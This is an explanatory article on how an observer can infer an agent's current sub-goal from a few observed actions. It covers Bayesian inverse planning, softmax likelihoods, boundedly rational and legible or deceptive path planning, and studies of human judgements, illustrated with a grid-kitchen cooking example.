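# Inferring another agent's current sub-goal from sparse observed actions

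## What a sub-goal is and how actions give evidence for it

Sub-goal inference is the problem of working out, from some of an agent's actions, which step of a larger task the agent is trying to complete now. The agent may be a person, a robot or a figure on a screen, and the observer may be a person or a program. Psychologists study the problem as part of theory of mind, the ability to infer the mental states behind others' actions. Computer scientists usually treat it as part of goal recognition, which means identifying an agent's goal from its observed behaviour. People routinely infer sub-goals when they work together. For example, someone helping with dinner sees a friend reach for the knife and the tomatoes, infers that the friend is about to chop the tomatoes, and starts on the lettuce.

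In inverse planning, an influential approach to this problem, the observer works out how an agent would plan for each possible sub-goal, then judges which one best explains the agent's actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared this to vision, which researchers often describe as "inverse graphics". Graphics produces an image from a scene, and vision must recover the scene from the image. Similarly, planning produces actions from a goal, and the observer must infer the goal from the actions. This inference is harder than planning because several goals can lead to the same action, and to choose between them the observer needs some prior knowledge of what agents want.

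### Sub-goals, actions, goals and plans

A sub-goal is the state an agent is currently trying to bring about on the way to a further goal. This definition builds on what Baker and colleagues call the most basic kind of goal, which is to bring about a particular state of the environment. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who leaves work to post a letter. She rarely walks from the office to the post office, but she knows the way from her usual café, so she heads for the café first. Being at the post office is her goal and being at the café is her sub-goal. Turning left outside the office is an action. Her route to the café is a plan, which Correa and colleagues define as a sequence of states that begins where the agent is and ends at the sub-goal. Many plans can serve one sub-goal, so an observer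 who correctly infers that she is heading for the café may still be wrong about her route.

*Structurally guided task decomposition in spatial navigation tasks* (2023) defines a subtask as reaching a sub-goal state, and likens it to an "option", a reinforcement learning term for a course of behaviour that runs until a stopping condition holds. Likewise, a sub-goal ends when it is reached, so once the walker is at the café, she needs another. Correa and colleagues allow the final goal to be a sub-goal too, since on the last leg of the walk the next state she needs to reach is being at the post office.

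Whether a step counts as an action or a sub-goal depends on how finely the modeller describes the task. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, distinguish compound tasks, which break down into smaller tasks, from primitive ones, which the agent carries out directly. In their kitchen example, making soup is compound, while picking up an onion and chopping it are primitive actions. In a more detailed kitchen model, where the cook has to walk to the vegetable, lift it and carry it square by square to a knife, chopping becomes a sub-goal that takes a dozen moves.

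Many of these studies use the word "intention" for what their models infer, but the term is broader than "sub-goal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists three forms of intention: intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. It also distinguishes prospective intention, which may concern something the agent has yet to start, from intention in action, which concerns what the agent is doing now. This distinction is often credited to the philosopher John Searle. A sub-goal is close to intention in action. A cook who is chopping a tomato and means to plate it afterwards has two intentions but only one current sub-goal.

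Intention also involves commitment. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. On his account, people tend to keep an intention without reconsidering it, work out how to carry it out, and fill in the details as circumstances change. A sub-goal in the models has none of these features. It is a state that the agent's present actions aim at, and the definition doesn't specify how committed the agent is to it.

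An agent can also knowingly bring about a state that is not one of its sub-goals. The encyclopedia discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He poisons the household intentionally, but his sub-goal is to fill the cistern, and he neither intends nor wants the harm.

### Two cooks in a grid kitchen

A simple kitchen inspired by the video game *Overcooked* illustrates these distinctions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built it for *Too many cooks* to test Bayesian Delegation, their model of how teammates work out who is doing what. The journal version, *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), describes the same kitchen.

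The kitchen is a grid. Tomatoes, lettuces and plates sit on counters and can be moved, while the knife station and delivery square are fixed. At each time step, both cooks simultaneously move north, south, east or west, or stay still. A cook who tries to walk through a counter or the other cook stays in place. Cooks pick up an object by moving into it, put it down by moving into a counter, and chop food by carrying it to the knife. They carry one object at a time and can't hand things to each other, but one can leave an object on a counter for the other to take. A round ends when the finished dish reaches the delivery square or after 100 time steps.

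There are three recipes. *Tomato* asks for one chopped tomato on a plate, delivered. *Tomato+Lettuce* adds a piece of lettuce, which the cooks also chop, plate and deliver. *Salad* puts both chopped foods on a single plate. Each recipe breaks down into what the studies call sub-tasks, and every sub-task has the same form: bring X and Y to the same place. Each has conditions for starting and conditions for being complete. For *Salad*, in one of its possible orders, they come to this:

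| Sub-goal | It can start when there is | It is complete when there is |
|---|---|---|
| Chop the tomato | an unchopped tomato | a chopped tomato |
| Chop the lettuce | an unchopped lettuce | a chopped lettuce |
| Combine them | a chopped tomato and a chopped lettuce | one pile of both |
| Plate the salad | a pile of both and an empty plate | a plate holding both |
| Deliver it | a plate holding both | a full plate on the delivery square |

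The cooks could also plate the tomato and then add the lettuce, or plate the lettuce first. Wang and colleagues generate these lists automatically. They write each recipe in STRIPS, a planning language from 1971 that describes every step by what must be true before it and what is true after it. A search program then finds all the shortest sequences of steps from the raw ingredients to the finished dish, and every step in any of those sequences becomes a sub-task.

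The starting conditions shorten the candidate set, the list of sub-goals that the observer considers possible. At the beginning of *Salad*, only the two chopping sub-goals can start, so the model gives the other steps a probability of zero until some food reaches the knife. The observer still has plenty to infer, because the recipe doesn't fix which cook should do which job, or in what order. It also doesn't fix where a chopped tomato and a plate should meet, since a cook can carry either one to the other.

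### What makes observations sparse

Sometimes an observer has little evidence because the agent has taken few actions so far. Participants in the kitchen study watched a few time steps before they judged what each cook was doing. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants saw an arrangement of blocks and a single action on it, and inferred which of two final arrangements the agent intended.

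Observations of an agent's actions can also be incomplete or unreliable. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) distinguishes partial observations, in which some of the agent's actions are missing or obscured, from noisy ones, which contain actions that may not belong to the plan, such as spurious readings from a faulty sensor. Researchers who test goal-recognition programs control how many actions are missing. The partial sequences in *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) show 10, 30, 50 or 70 per cent of an agent's actions.

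Evidence can also be scarce because the observed actions fit more than one sub-goal, and watching longer doesn't always help. Baker and colleagues imagine a head chef who sends a line cook for two raw eggs, which could equally well be for a frittata or a soufflé. In their maze experiments, people remained uncertain between two goals as long as the agent's path was close to the shortest route to both. In one of the kitchen scenes, the left-hand cook puts a chopped tomato on the counter at the second time step. The cook may be passing it across for plating or moving it out of the way to chop the lettuce, and plating becomes the more probable explanation only after a few more steps. The number of actions is therefore a poor measure of the evidence, since ten steps along a corridor that leads to two ingredients can provide less of it than one step at the fork.

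### How a sub-goal makes some actions more likely

To judge which actions suit a sub-goal, an observer needs a description of the agent's situation. Inverse planning generally uses a Markov decision process, which consists of a state (everything relevant about the world and the agent); the actions open to the agent; a rule for how each action changes the state, possibly with some uncertainty; and the rewards or penalties for acting. "Markov" means that what happens next is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how that state came about. In Baker and colleagues' head chef example, the state includes the staff, ingredients, burners and counter space. The chef's actions include delegating tasks and cooking in person, and their outcomes are uncertain because preparation times vary. The grid kitchen is much simpler. Its state is a list of objects with their locations and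 conditions, each time step carries a penalty of 1, and moving adds a further 0.1.

Within such a process, every action has a value, Q, for each sub-goal. Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action now and then acts as well as it can until the sub-goal is complete. If all rewards are negative, Q is negative too, and the best action is the one with Q closest to zero. The same action can have a high Q for one sub-goal and a low Q for another, and an observer can use this difference to infer which sub-goal the agent is pursuing.

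The next ingredient is the likelihood, the probability of an action if a given sub-goal were the agent's own. Wang and colleagues use the standard form:

P(action | state, sub-goal) ∝ exp(β × Q)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the observer computes exp(β × Q) for every action the agent could have taken and divides each result by their sum, an operation called softmax. Better actions get higher probabilities, but no action has zero probability.

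The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent is assumed to choose the best action. At β = 0, all actions are equally probable whatever the agent wants, and as β grows without limit, the probability that the agent takes the best action approaches 1. Wang and colleagues set β to 1.3, the value at which the model's inferences best matched people's ratings. According to Wu and colleagues, β was the only parameter tuned to those ratings.

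Other papers use variants of this formula. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) adds a minus sign because its Q is the cost of the best plan that starts with the action, and a high cost should make the action less likely. Zhang and colleagues apply the formula one level above actions, to the choice of how to break a task into parts, so an agent in their model tends to choose a lower-cost breakdown.

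Bayes' rule then turns the likelihood around. The observer starts with a prior, the probability of each candidate before seeing the action. Multiplying each prior by the likelihood gives

P(sub-goal | state, action) ∝ P(sub-goal) × P(action | state, sub-goal)

and dividing by the total over all candidates gives the posterior, the probability of each sub-goal after the action. With several actions, the observer multiplies in one likelihood for each.

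### One cook, one step

Suppose a cook stands four steps from a tomato on the left and four steps from a lettuce on the right. The cook may step left, step right or stay. Let Q be minus the total number of time steps needed to reach the ingredient, counting the present one. If the cook steps left, the tomato takes that step and three more, so Q is −4. The lettuce takes that step and five more, so Q is −6. With β = 1.3, the softmax gives these likelihoods:

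| Action | Q for tomato | Q for lettuce | Probability if tomato | Probability if lettuce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step left | −4 | −6 | 0.743 | 0.055 |
| Stay | −5 | −5 | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| Step right | −6 | −4 | 0.055 | 0.743 |

The cook steps left. A cook who wants the tomato is e^(1.3 × 2) = e^2.6, or about 13.5, times as likely to do this as one who wants the lettuce. If the observer thought both goals equally likely beforehand, the posterior for the tomato is 13.5 / 14.5, or 0.93. In 100 trips to the tomato and 100 to the lettuce, about 74 of the tomato trips and five or six of the lettuce trips would begin with a step left, so roughly 93 per cent of the trips that begin this way would be to the tomato.

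The posterior also depends on the prior. If the recipe has made the lettuce more urgent, the observer might give the tomato a prior of only 0.2. The odds for the tomato then start at 1 to 4, and the step multiplies them by 13.5, which gives a posterior of 0.77. The observer favours the tomato after the step, but less confidently than with the earlier prior.

Changing β also changes the result. At a β of 0.5, the step favours the tomato by a factor of only e, about 2.7, so with equal priors the tomato's probability is 0.73. An observer who thinks the cook is careless learns less from each step. With a very large β, a single step left practically rules out the lettuce, so if the cook wanted the lettuce and stepped left by mistake, the observer would dismiss the correct sub-goal.

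Programs that only accept or reject a hypothesis run the same risk. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent who is making soup, picks up an onion, chops it, and then picks up a plate before going back to the soup. If the program's description of soup-making doesn't include picking up a plate at that point, it rejects soup, however well the other actions fit. If every action instead has a nonzero probability under every candidate, an action that fits a candidate poorly lowers its posterior, and later actions can raise it again. In the corridor, a step left followed by a step right returns the odds to exactly their starting value.

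The example leaves out parts of the kitchen study, but most of them make little difference. Adding the study's 0.1 for each move would raise the factor from 13.5 to about 17. The additional trip from the tomato to the knife would lower Q by the same amount for all three actions, so it cancels when the observer divides by the sum.

### Evidence depends on the alternatives

The division matters because raw exponentials can't be compared across sub-goals. The likelihood is proportional to exp(β × Q) only across the actions open to an agent with one particular sub-goal. Suppose the tomato is four steps to the left and the lettuce is six steps to the left. A step left has Q = −4 for the tomato and −6 for the lettuce, as in the first layout, but it is now the best move for either ingredient and has a probability of 0.743 under each sub-goal. Observing it therefore leaves any prior over the two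 sub-goals unchanged. The raw exponentials would have favoured the tomato by 13.5 to 1 merely because it is closer. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) makes the general point that an observed action is informative only by comparison with what the agent could have done and didn't. The step left was informative in the first layout because the cook could have stepped towards the lettuce instead, whereas here stepping left also leads to the lettuce.

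When some actions are unseen, the observer lists the sequences that could have happened and adds up their probabilities. In the first layout, suppose the observer looks away for two time steps and then finds the cook one square to the left. The cook either stepped and then waited or waited and then stepped. Together these sequences have a probability of 0.30 if the cook wants the tomato and 0.022 if the cook wants the lettuce, which again favours the tomato by about 13.5 to 1. The observer loses no evidence by looking away here, because the order of the two actions was not informative. The observer could lose much more in a larger kitchen, where the cook might have picked something up and put it down again in the meantime.

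An observer often doesn't know how much of its plan an agent has completed. Zhang and colleagues' model therefore assigns a probability to each possible stopping point, which gives short plans an advantage. If every stopping point is equally likely, from no actions completed to all of them, a four-action plan has a one in five chance of being exactly one action along, and an eight-action plan has a one in nine chance. After a single action that fits both plans perfectly, the observer favours the shorter plan by 9 to 5, other things being equal. Zhang and colleagues note that people show a similar preference for shorter completions.

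Nearness counts as evidence in this model but not in the step-by-step calculation, because the two make different assumptions about when the observer looks. Wang and colleagues include nearness through their prior, which gives more weight to sub-tasks that the cooks can finish sooner. Their likelihood ignores it, as in the corridor.

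## What the observer must assume about how the agent plans

The corridor calculation assumes that the cook tends to choose actions that are efficient for their sub-goal, given what they believe. "Tends to" allows for error, and β sets how much. An efficient action leads to the sub-goal with little effort compared with the alternatives, so the observer needs some idea of how much effort each action takes. Beliefs matter because a cook who walks to an empty counter may be acting efficiently if they think there is a plate on it. The formula for the grid kitchen uses the actual state of the kitchen, so it assumes the cooks' beliefs are true.

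### Where the assumption comes from

An earlier philosophical version of the assumption is the intentional stance, a strategy for predicting behaviour that Daniel Dennett described in *True Believers* (1981). The predictor treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to further its goals given those beliefs. By default, the predictor assumes the agent believes every relevant truth that its experience has made available, and attributes a false belief only with an explanation of how the agent acquired it. The predictor also starts by assuming perfect rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate", although Dennett set aside the problem of how to interpret agents who reason badly.

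Inverse planning applies this strategy in reverse, inferring goals from actions. Its rationality parameter, β, is a crude way to lower the assumed rationality of the agent, because it represents every lapse as a poor choice of a single action.

Psychologists have found a simpler form of the same reasoning in infants. Csibra and Gergely call it teleological in *Teleological understanding of actions*. An observer reasoning this way takes a behaviour to be aimed at an end state if it is the most efficient means available to the agent in that environment. Gergely and colleagues tested 12-month-olds for this in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). The infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle, as *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes. After the experimenters removed the rectangle, infants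 looked longer when the circle went on jumping than when it took a new, straight path, which suggests that the needless jump surprised them.

Infants also expect agents to consider danger as well as distance. Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Ground*, showed 12- to 15-month-olds an animated agent that jumped over trenches of different depths. The jumps were physically identical and the agent never fell, but the infants still expected it to avoid the deeper trenches. They also inferred which goal it preferred from how much danger it accepted to reach each one.

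According to Csibra and Gergely, infants can do all of this without thinking about minds. The teleological observer judges efficiency in the world as it is, while Dennett's predictor judges whether the agent acts "efficiently in the world described by her beliefs", but both make the same calculation. Observers can also use it to infer things other than goals. One-year-olds who see an agent jump on its way to a goal infer that there is a barrier, even when they can't see the place where it would be.

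### An agent that plans a few steps at a time

The softmax formula treats each inefficient step as an independent error, so it can mislead the observer when one bad plan produces several of them. Suppose the cook in the corridor takes three steps right, towards the lettuce, then three steps left. With β = 1.3, each step right multiplies the odds for the lettuce by 13.5, and each step left divides them by 13.5. The lettuce leads by about 2,400 to 1 after the three steps right and by about 180 to 1 after one step back, and the odds are even again only after all three steps back. If the cook has not changed goals, a person would probably favour the tomato much sooner, because a cook who wanted the lettuce would be unlikely to turn round one step short of it.

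Now suppose that the cook makes a plan and follows it, apart from an accidental wrong step one time in fifty. The plan is correct nine times in ten. Otherwise, the cook heads for the wrong ingredient, notices after three steps and turns round. The three steps to the right then favour the lettuce by only 9 to 1, because a single mistaken plan would explain all three. The first step back is 49 times as likely if the cook wants the tomato as if the cook wants the lettuce, which puts the tomato ahead by about 5 to 1.

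*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a general version of this idea. Its agent plans only when it reaches the end of its current plan or finds itself in a state that the plan didn't anticipate. It then draws a random search budget, the number of states it will consider before it stops. The search usually goes first to states with a low estimated total cost, meaning the cost of getting there plus a rough guess at the cost from there to the goal, but randomness can lead it elsewhere. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the route to the last state it considered. The end of each partial plan is in effect a sub-goal. With the settings that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used to generate their inefficient examples, the budget averages 38 states.

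The observer doesn't see the agent's plans, so it has to add up the possibilities:

P(actions | goal) = sum over plans of P(actions | plan) × P(plan | goal)

There are far too many plans to list. Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the algorithm that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed, works with a sample of them:

1. Draw a set of hypotheses. Each has a goal, drawn from the prior, an empty plan and the same weight.
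2. When a new observation arrives, move every hypothesis forward one step. If its plan covers this step, read off the action. If the plan has run out, run the agent's planning procedure to extend it.
3. Multiply each weight by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis. A small allowance for faulty observation stops a near miss from falling to zero.
4. If a few hypotheses come to hold most of the weight, drop weak ones and copy strong ones. Then try changing some of them, either to a goal close to where the agent now is or to a new plan from around the point where the old one went wrong.
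5. Add up the weights for each goal to get the posterior.

The hypothetical agents plan as they go, so the observer can too. Unlike the standard model, it never has to find the best course of action from every state for every goal.

The researchers compared SIPS with people's judgements in a maze game called *Doors, Keys & Gems*. An agent wants one of three gems, some of which are behind locked doors, and each key opens one door and is then used up. Eight people watched ten trajectories and judged the agent's goal every six time steps. In one trajectory, the agent picks up a key, sets off, then has to go back for another. On that trajectory, the correlation (r) with people's average judgements was 0.99 for SIPS and 0.80 for the standard model, which puts softmax noise on each action. The standard model kept giving a high probability to the wrong gem after the agent had turned back, because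 it treats undoing earlier moves as fairly likely noise. The corridor model is slow to lower the probability of the lettuce for the same reason.

Across all ten trajectories, the correlations were 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the standard model. This was a pilot, and the researchers had designed six of the trajectories to show inefficiency or failure, where the two models should differ most. The standard model's values were also approximate, because the maze has about 100,000 states and the full calculation didn't converge. To compensate, the researchers gave it each full trajectory in advance so that it computed values for the states the agent would visit.

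A separate test used trajectories from five people playing the game. Three quarters of the way through a trajectory, SIPS ranked the player's true goal first 79 per cent of the time, so its assumptions about planning worked at least adequately for real players. SIPS and the standard model choose among the same three gems with the same equal priors, so the improvement comes entirely from the likelihood.

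### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Short-sighted planning can also put a goal permanently out of reach. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent in the maze that needs to collect two more keys to get the red gem. It uses the key it has to open the first door, then gets stuck at the second. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would fail. At that moment, the standard model's probability for the red gem fell and its probability for the yellow gem rose, because the yellow gem was the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

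Alanqary and colleagues extended the SIPS model to cover three kinds of mistake. An agent may briefly pursue a garbled version of its goal, follow a short-sighted plan, or carry out an action it didn't plan. They compared the full model with standard SIPS and with versions that each left out one kind of mistake.

The first experiment used 16 maze trajectories and kept the answers of 18 participants. The maze model did not include mistaken goals, because the goal of getting a gem is too simple to get wrong. The second experiment, with 27 participants, used a game in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In both experiments, participants saw efficient trajectories and ones with each kind of mistake, and were paid more when they gave the true goal a higher probability. In one scene, the agent spells "paer" and later corrects it. People inferred "pear" once all four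 letters were in the stack, while the standard model gave "reap" a higher probability because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

The full model's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, the highest overall figure in each experiment. But models that allowed only for slips did slightly better on the maze trajectories that contained only slips, and with the blocks, simpler models had a slight advantage on both slips and short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that the short-sighted plans went wrong too briefly to matter, since the agent had to undo only one or two actions, which an observer could easily take for slips. A model of planning therefore helps most when an agent follows a bad plan for some time.

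The standard model's best-fitting rationality parameter in the maze was 0.125, the lowest of the six values the researchers tried. At that setting, the first step in the corridor would favour the tomato by only 1.3 to 1. The standard model could accommodate agents that made mistakes only by treating all their actions as weak evidence.

The researchers conclude that people intuitively distinguish between kinds of mistake, but their follow-up questions give less support to this. Participants noticed 81 per cent of the mistakes in the maze and 70 per cent of those with the blocks, yet they correctly identified slips only 20 per cent of the time. People may be able to discount a mistake without knowing what kind it is.

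Short-sighted plans and slips change the likelihood. Mistaken goals can change either the likelihood or the candidate set, depending on what the observer wants to know. To infer which word the agent wants to spell, the observer keeps the same five candidate words and accounts for the misspelling in the likelihood. To infer what the agent is trying to build at this moment, the observer has to include "paer" in the candidate set, with some prior probability that the agent has confused it with "pear".

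### Inability or preference

An observer can also misjudge what an agent is able to do. If a cook keeps walking past an unchopped tomato, the observer may conclude that chopping isn't the cook's sub-goal, when in fact the cook can't use the knife. Csibra and Gergely note that infants who know little about how bodies work may expect a person to perform an impossible action because it looks like the most efficient one.

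*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating what an unfamiliar partner can do. The method describes the partner by a list of abilities, each present or absent, and includes these in the rule for how actions change the state. If the partner lacks the ability an action needs, the action changes nothing. The program samples possible lists, works out how the team would complete the task under each one, and keeps the lists whose predictions resemble what happened. An ability counts as present if it appears in more than half of the lists kept.

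With simulated partners in a household-tidying task, the program identified nearly all of 20 abilities correctly after five tasks. It was less accurate with people. Fifteen participants each played 15 rounds of an *Overcooked*-style game with some actions disabled. When the program compared each round with a single predicted course of events, its error rates were 49, 75 and 46 per cent for the three patterns of ability in the study. Players often did the job in a sensible way that the planner hadn't predicted, so the program rejected the correct list of abilities. When Tisnikar and colleagues compared each round with up to 50 predicted courses, the errors fell to 29, 39 and 27 per cent. This is a clear improvement, but the result is still weak because two of the three patterns lacked only three of the ten abilities, and an observer who assumed that those players could do everything would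 have had an error rate of 30 per cent.

The program also knows the team's goal from the start. An observer who is unsure of both the sub-goal and the abilities has to infer them together, and either may explain the same behaviour. Suppose the observer starts with a 10 per cent probability that the cook can't chop, and expects a cook who can chop to pick up a waiting tomato eight times in ten. If the cook walks past one tomato, the probability that the cook can't chop rises to 36 per cent. After a second, it rises to 74 per cent. But this calculation assumes that an able cook decides independently each time, and one who prefers plating would walk past both tomatoes too. Tisnikar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model preferences, and propose estimating them together with abilities.

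A missing ability affects all three parts of the inference. It changes the value of actions and therefore the likelihood, and the observer needs a prior over abilities as well as over sub-goals. If the agent knows its own limits, as Tisnikar and colleagues assume, the observer can also remove any sub-goal the agent can't complete from the candidate set.

### Agents that know they have an audience

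So far we have assumed that the agent acts as if nobody were watching. An agent that knows it is being observed may choose actions partly for what they reveal. Suppose a cook wants a tomato two squares west and four squares north, and there is also a lettuce two squares east and four squares north. The cook can reach the tomato in six steps by going either west or north first. If the cook goes west first, the opening step favours the tomato by 13.5 to 1. If the cook goes all the way north first, the tomato and the lettuce remain equally probable for four steps. A cook who wants help should therefore go west first, and one who wants secrecy should go north first.

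Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that roboticists had tended to conflate. Motion is predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Their experiments supported the prediction that the two can conflict. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a robot arm reaching for one of two neighbouring objects is most predictable if it moves in a straight line, but more legible if it curves away from the other object early on.

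To plan legible motion, the robot needs a model of its observer. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) gives the one that Dragan and colleagues used. With a prior over goals added, it is

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−cost so far − lowest remaining cost) / exp(−lowest total cost from the start)

The robot scores a path by the probability that an observer would give to the true goal at each moment, with early moments counting for more. The formula assumes a naive observer, who believes the robot is only trying to be efficient. This works because the robot exaggerates its movement in the direction of its real goal, so a naive observer identifies that goal sooner.

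In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that deliberate deviation made a robot's motion easier to read up to a point, beyond which people became confused and significantly less confident about its intent. The formula can't reproduce this loss of confidence. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer divides by the total, and even a very indirect path counts against none of them. To represent the confusion, the observer would need another candidate goal, such as "something else".

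An observer who knows that the agent wants to be understood can learn more by changing the likelihood so that an action's value includes the probability a naive observer would give to the true sub-goal after seeing that action. Suppose there is also a plate four squares directly north of the cook. Under the ordinary likelihood, a step north favours the plate over the tomato by only about 1.6 to 1, because north and west are equally good first moves towards the tomato. But a cook who wanted the tomato and wanted to be understood would have gone west, so the step north is stronger evidence for the plate under the changed likelihood.

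A naive observer can badly misjudge a deceptive agent's goal. Masters and Sardina studied deceptive path planning, in which an agent tries to reach its destination without giving it away. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) sets out their definitions. A step is deceptive if it leaves a naive observer thinking some other goal is at least as probable as the real one. Every path has a last deceptive point, even if only the start, and the distance from there to the goal measures how far the deception extends. If the tomato and lettuce are the only candidate goals, a cook who goes four squares north and then two west to the tomato reaches this point at the turn, two steps from the goal. Masters and Sardina also show that once an agent is close enough to its goal, deception is no longer worthwhile and the agent should go straight there.

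An observer who suspects deception needs a likelihood for each motive and a prior over motives. In the corridor example, suppose the observer thinks the cook is equally likely to be honest or to feint by starting towards the wrong ingredient. A step left then has a probability of 0.40 whichever ingredient the cook wants, so it doesn't help the observer tell which one that is. If the observer thinks a feint is more likely than not, a step left favours the lettuce, and a cook who knows this can deceive the observer by walking straight to the tomato. Neither side can settle on a fixed rule if the other can learn it, and *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) considers an observer that learns over repeated encounters. The candidate set can stay the same throughout, since the cook still wants either the tomato or the lettuce.

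### Observers who consider only the obvious plans

All these repairs improve the observer's account of the agent, but people's inferences can also differ from the standard model's because people don't carry out the full calculation. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) gives the example of a robot that collects three parts to make a key for either an orange or a green door. The robot's path so far looks like the start of a plan for the orange key. A careful observer would notice that there was a shorter way to collect the orange parts and conclude that the robot wants the green key. Nakahashi and Yamada argue that people often answer orange because they consider only a few plans that are easy to predict.

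Nakahashi and Yamada model this bias by changing one term in the sum over plans given earlier. Full inverse planning uses the probability of the observed actions under each plan. Their model instead uses the probability of the plan given the actions, which is higher for plans that the agent could finish with little effort from where it is now. The observer therefore gives more weight to what would be easy to do next, and less to whether the agent's earlier moves were efficient.

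Forty-seven adults in Japan took part in a test of both models. In each of nine scenes, they saw part of an agent's path as it collected coloured shapes and rated four products that it might be making. The scenes contained several copies of each part, so there were many ways to make each product. The biased model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.916, compared with 0.765 for full inverse planning. The full model also tended to fit worse when the agent had more types of part left to collect, and so more possible ways to continue, but the biased model did not.

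Nakahashi and Yamada designed the scenes to make the two models favour different products, so the models may differ less in ordinary situations. The biased model fitted most participants' ratings better, but full inverse planning was a better fit for some. The biased model improved when they adjusted the strength of the bias for each person.

The change is formally in the likelihood, but it works partly like a prior that favours goals the agent can finish soon. Wang and colleagues also used such a prior in the kitchen. Unlike the other repairs, which correct the account of the agent, this one describes a limitation of the observer. If the agent in these scenes does plan efficiently, adding the bias would make a program's inferences more like people's but possibly less accurate.

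## One goal, a chain of sub-goals, or a change of mind

A woman is walking down a street when she suddenly stops, turns and runs back the way she came. Baker and colleagues open their 2009 paper with this case and suggest three explanations. She may have a single goal and be moving toward it erratically. She may have finished an errand that the observer didn't notice, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to the next one. Or she may have changed her mind about where to go.

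The explanations differ in how much her earlier steps reveal about where she is going now. If she has had one goal throughout, every step is evidence about it. If she has just finished an errand or changed her mind, the steps before the turn are mostly evidence about a goal she no longer has. The errand and the change of mind also lead to different predictions about other days, because someone who went that way to post a letter might well do so again, while someone who changed her mind has no reason to repeat the detour.

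### Three priors over goals

Baker and colleagues express each explanation as a different prior over goals and combine it with the softmax likelihood. In the single-goal model, the agent pursues one goal until it reaches it. Like the standard model that Alanqary and colleagues tested, this model can explain a detour only as noise, with a low β.

The sub-goal model adds a possible stop on the way to the agent's final goal. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) describes a version in which, with probability κ, the agent has to pass through some intermediate point, and otherwise it heads straight for its final goal. Before any actions are observed, every intermediate point is equally likely. The idea comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*.

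The changing-goal model allows the agent to switch goals after any action. With k possible goals and a switching probability of γ, the 2007 paper gives the rule as

P(next goal = i | present goal = j) = 1 − γ if i = j, and γ / (k − 1) otherwise

If γ is 0, the changing-goal model is the same as the single-goal model. If γ is (k − 1) / k, the agent in effect picks a goal at random at every step. The 2009 paper says this happens at γ = 1. It also swaps the models' numbering, so "M2" is the changing-goal model in the 2009 paper but the sub-goal model in the 2007 paper.

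To use the rule, the observer moves a little probability from each goal to the others before every new action, then multiplies by the likelihood as usual. In the corridor example, the cook walks three steps towards the lettuce and then turns back. With a single goal, the lettuce was still ahead by about 180 to 1 after the first step back. If the cook can switch goals with probability 0.1 before each step, the lettuce leads by 108 to 1 after the three steps towards it, but allowing for a switch cuts this to about 8 to 1 before the next step. The first step back puts the tomato ahead by 1.6 to 1, and the second by about 20 to 1. However long the cook has been walking towards the lettuce, the odds in its favour before a new step can't exceed 9 to 1, because there is always a one in ten chance that the goal has just changed. The value of γ therefore controls how quickly old evidence fades.

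At the extreme, an observer uses only the agent's latest move and infers that its goal is probably whatever it moved towards. Baker and colleagues use this motion-cue rule as a simple alternative to inverse planning, based on earlier proposals that people infer intentions from low-level motion cues.

### Judgements during and after the action

Baker and colleagues compared the four models with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 16 people from MIT's volunteer pool watched a small circle move around a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. The instructions described the circle as an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. A wall, either solid or with a gap in the middle, extended up from the bottom edge. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the alien arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

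The changing-goal model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.97, compared with 0.96 for the motion-cue rule, 0.93 for the sub-goal model and 0.82 for the single-goal model. The first two correlations are close because most of the paths were easy to interpret. When an agent moves steadily towards one place, its latest move suggests the same goal as its whole path.

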